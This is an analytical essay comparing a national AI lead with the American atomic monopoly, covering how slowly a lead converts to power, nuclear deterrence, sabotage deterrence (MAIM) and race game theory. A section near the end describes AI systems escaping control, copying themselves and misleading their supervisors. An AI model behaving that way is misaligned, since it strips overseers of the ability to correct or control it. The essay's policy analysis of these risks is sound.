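The doubling times are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. Doubling every six weeks would mean growing about 65,500-fold in two years. Nothing physical could do that, so the doubling would have to stop when chips or electricity ran short. Different capabilities would also grow at different rates. If research doubled every six weeks but drone factories doubled only once a year, a six-month lead would give the leader 16 times the research and 1.4 times the factories. The starting level also matters, since two bombs multiplied by 16 make 32, about a quarter of the minimum that the Air Force wanted in 1945.

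### The case that conversion is slow

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took a more cautious view in August 2026. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that artificial general intelligence is imminent or already exists, and examines what the United States or China could do with it. The first to build it would not automatically dominate the other. Its government would have to find valuable tasks that the AI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS thinks that this could sometimes prove unworkable. The report describes five ways in which AGI could shift power:

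- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over what people around the world read and believe
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions
- political effects at home and abroad that follow from the technology

Of the ways transformative AI could shift power, the atomic monopoly closely resembles only the military one, because bombs added nothing to what American factories could produce. AI therefore offers its holder more routes to power than the bomb did. But losing control of the AI would weaken the leader, and the political effects might too. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the loser would still have time to recover.

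The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that a general-purpose technology such as electricity makes a country powerful when its industries adopt it widely, which takes decades and many trained engineers, so the country that invents it may not benefit most. Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces in 2023. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites their article to support the claim that if AI spreads gradually, other states could probably keep up militarily. Atomic bombs were much easier to adopt because the Air Force could use them without changing the rest of the economy, but it still took years to prepare enough crews and aircraft. The weakness of Ding's argument is that AI might do much of the work of adoption itself. Engineers had to rebuild factories around electric motors, whereas a capable AI agent could use the software a company already has.

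Software would not remove every delay. The political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production methods and an army that has learned to use it. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree or lack information. OpenAI suggests that the early Cold War may be the closest historical parallel to AI's effect on international security, but notes that adapting to the new weapons took decades. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a government with a spectacular weapon would still have to find a way to achieve its political aims. The monopoly years support this, since the bomb did not loosen Stalin's hold on Romania or Bulgaria.

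*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models when an early lead fades and when it grows. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, in how widely each uses it, and in hardware. Better technology encourages wider use, the leader learns from that use, and the profits pay for more hardware. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the leads fell into two groups. Either copying and the slow pace of investment let the follower catch up, or even a modest lead grew into economic dominance.

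Sytsma found that wide use of AI and reinvestment could be enough for dominance, even without AI that rapidly improves itself. A follower could do much more about the gap while it was small. These results show that lasting dominance is possible under the model's assumptions, but not how likely it is. Those assumptions include that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners never lose control of it.

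### Would a leader be more willing to act?

For Truman, using the bomb meant killing the people of a city. An AI leader might have less bloody options, such as disabling an army's computers. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that very accurate missiles with small warheads could destroy a country's nuclear forces while killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions. If that is right, the revulsion Truman expressed would restrain a future president less. Americans would still object to striking first, but officials would find that objection harder to defend if an attack seemed likely to kill relatively few people and the opportunity to strike was about to end.

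Bostrom suggests that people might decline to use a decisive advantage because they are content with less than everything, are unsure what would happen, fail to agree among themselves or dislike the costs of a takeover. Truman's government fits this description well. Its officials formally postponed deciding whether to use the bomb even in a war, and few of them knew how many bombs there were. But this is one government under one president, and another might behave differently. Anthropic similarly argues that the political system in which the most capable AI appears will shape whose interests that AI serves.

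A leader could also use AI without threatening anyone. Amodei proposes offering the benefits of powerful AI to countries that support a coalition of democracies. The atomic monopoly probably also helped Washington more in its relations with allies than in its bargaining with Stalin. If an AI lead is useful mainly for attracting partners, a government could use it heavily without starting a war.

### The laggard now has nuclear weapons

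Until August 1949 the Soviet Union could answer an atomic attack only by occupying Western Europe with its army, and it had to fear American nuclear weapons while it caught up. Today China and Russia could destroy American cities, and the United States could destroy theirs. In an AI race between nuclear powers, the laggard therefore already has a weapon that could make the leader's victory worthless.

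Fearon thinks AGI will not change this. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, conflicts between great powers were like wrestling matches, which the bigger side usually won. Now they are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state can win if it cares more. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. On this view, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let the leader conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

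To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once or intercept those that survived. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could do this with better sensors, vast numbers of tiny drones and thousands of interceptors for each missile. Fearon replies that thousands of untested steps would all have to work the first time. Even with superintelligence, the leader could not rehearse the attack on the real target. The rival could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons near the attacker's cities.

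Pimpale argues the opposite from costs. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. AI could reverse this by doing most of the engineering and paperwork that make weapons expensive. He supposes that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000, but he forecasts only about a tenfold fall in military costs by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, so the leader would not yet have the advantage he describes. The leader would also need large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines. A rival could see many of the satellites being launched and would have years to respond.

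Both views may be right, but about different leads. A lead of a few months looks too short to build such a system, while a lead of ten years might be long enough. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the outcome would be limited or dangerous in either case. If nuclear deterrence holds, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, though it could win more wars in third countries. If deterrence looks likely to fail, the laggard may give more officers the authority to launch, or build systems that launch automatically, which would raise the risk of accidental war. It might do this even if it was wrong about what the leader's AI could do.

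### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that because sole possession of superintelligence could be overwhelming, no great power would let a rival get it. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival close to dominance would sabotage the rival's project, and because every leading state would expect this, none would make an open bid for dominance. Possible attacks range from covert tampering with a training run to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the present situation.

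This is preventive action by the country that is behind, whereas Americans in the 1940s debated preventive war when their own country was ahead. An attack might also be more likely to work than one in 1949, because large data centres are easier to find than the closed Soviet cities in the Urals were.

A government would find it harder to decide when to attack. The first atomic explosion was a definite event, but CNAS warns that AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight. A state might wait for proof and act too late, or act on suspicion and start a conflict over an ordinary commercial model. Pimpale notes that interference works only early. Once the leader has trained a powerful system, destroying one data centre may not destroy every copy.

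Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that the victim of a cyberattack, sabotage or assassination may not know whom to punish. This secrecy makes sabotage tempting, but it also weakens MAIM as a deterrent, because a developer that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault has no reason to slow down. If the victim does identify the attacker, it may retaliate, and both sides have nuclear weapons.

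The Lowy Institute doubts that deterrence can hold if the first state to deploy AGI wins everything, because each side would then have a reason to launch an unfinished, unsafe system to stop the other from deploying first. This is a serious problem if the prize is as large as the institute supposes, but the argument is much weaker if a lead fades or is slow to turn into power.

Sabotage would more likely delay a project than end it, since the attacked country would keep its researchers and could rebuild. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest making AI systems and their infrastructure resilient enough that an attack would not be worth attempting. Resilience would reassure a government that fears sabotage, but it would also protect a project that rivals had good reason to fear. The claim that MAIM already restrains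 anyone is as hard to test as the claim that the bomb restrained Stalin, since a government that abandons a plan out of fear may leave no record of it.

### A lead that companies hold

The American government owned the bombs and the factories that made them, whereas private companies own the leading American AI models and run them on computers they own or rent. The government therefore has less direct control over the lead than Truman had over the bomb. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asked some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. The historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

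Companies also have no reason to leave a lead unused, since they make money by selling access to their models. Commercial use can strengthen a country's economy even if nobody decides to seek dominance. Military use would require the company's cooperation or a government takeover, and arranging either might use up much of a six-month lead. But soldiers, officials and companies could come to depend on a model before Congress had debated what it was for.

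Private control also creates a danger at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power over their own country, which democratic checks might not contain. This applies to a president as much as to a company head, so moving the lead from companies to the state would settle who commands it in a war but would not remove the domestic danger.

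### A lead that the holder may not control

An atomic bomb could explode by accident, but an advanced AI system might pursue its own aims against its developer's wishes, copy itself or mislead the people supervising it. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to sweep aside armies, alliances and industry.

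Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew so fast that rivals could not keep up. Developers would then also have the least time to test it and correct mistakes, so the conditions that make a lead valuable would also make the AI harder to control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is.

The possibility of losing control of an AI system could restrain a cautious leader, who might refuse to connect a poorly understood system to weapons. But an actual loss of control could remove the restraints that applied to Truman. Bostrom suggests that people might not use a decisive advantage because of their doubts, disagreements and limited ambitions, and he questions whether a superintelligent machine would share these. If a system escaped control, its makers' moderation would have little effect on what it did.

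### What this means for racing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal development and a faster approach that puts less effort into reducing risks. In the model, countries are more likely to hurry when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk exceeds the benefit, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable.

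A similar game with invented numbers shows why. If both countries hurry or neither does, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one hurries, its chance rises to 80%. If the winner hurried, both countries suffer the same expected harm from unsafe AI. The table gives the expected payoff to one country.

| Prize for first and second; harm | Both careful | Hurry alone | Careful while the rival hurries | Both hurry |
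|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 40; harm 20 | 70 | 72 | 36 | 50 |
| 100 and 40; harm 50 | 70 | 48 | 12 | 20 |
| 75 and 65; harm 20 | 70 | 57 | 51 | 50 |

With a large prize and a harm of 20, each country does better by hurrying whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 50 when both could have had 70 by being careful. When the harm rises to 50, a country does better to be careful if its rival is careful, but to hurry if its rival hurries. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence. In the last row, winning is worth little more than losing, so a country does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

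The last row describes a world where leads are short and hard to use. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports this view, arguing that a very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over rivals with today's systems, but probably not over rivals only slightly behind, and that current security cannot stop a determined state from stealing models. If so, a government that skips safety work to build such an AI a few months earlier accepts a large risk for a small gain.

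Defenders of racing can reply that nobody knows the size of the prize. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the gap between first and second prize is 60, as in the first row, and a 90% chance that it is 10, as in the last. The expected gap is 15. With a harm of 20, the official would still be careful if the rival was careful but would now hurry if the rival hurried. A small chance of a decisive lead is therefore enough to bring back the trust dilemma. Companies may also race for customers even if military dominance is out of reach.

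Aschenbrenner instead replies that a lead is valuable because it gives the leader time to work on safety. He suggests that developers might need to pause for six months at a critical point, and warns that a two-month lead would not allow this. But recent estimates put the American lead over China at only months, so by his own reasoning it may already be too short for the pause. His argument is a better case for protecting model weights and secrets, which could lengthen the lead, than for hurrying. It also depends on the leader stopping to do the safety work. Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition already makes companies cut corners.

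A government that believes a lead could be decisive will fear losing much more, and may accept risks that it would otherwise refuse. Katzke and Futerman answer that this belief is equally a reason not to race. A rival that shares it may attack before the project is finished, and a victorious government might still lose control of the system or of its own democracy. They conclude that both sides should prefer an agreement they can verify. Aschenbrenner considers such a treaty fanciful, because a country could break out of it quickly and a rival left months behind might never catch up.

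The disagreement is partly about inspection, as it was in 1946. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think that military and civilian AI are so closely connected that inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. Today's AI development supports their view, because the most capable models are general systems built largely for sale. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as separate hardware, that would make military systems recognisable. These standards would make inspection less intrusive, but they would not limit a commercial model that was dangerous in itself.

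Ferguson wants a new détente based on AI arms control and draws on the late 1950s and early 1960s, when both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals. The Baruch Plan had failed earlier, when only the United States had the bomb. Pimpale explains that an unequal position makes agreement hard because the leader has little reason to sign a treaty that benefits only the laggard. Governments that want limits on AI therefore have a better chance of agreeing on them while the lead is small and neither side can be sure of winning.
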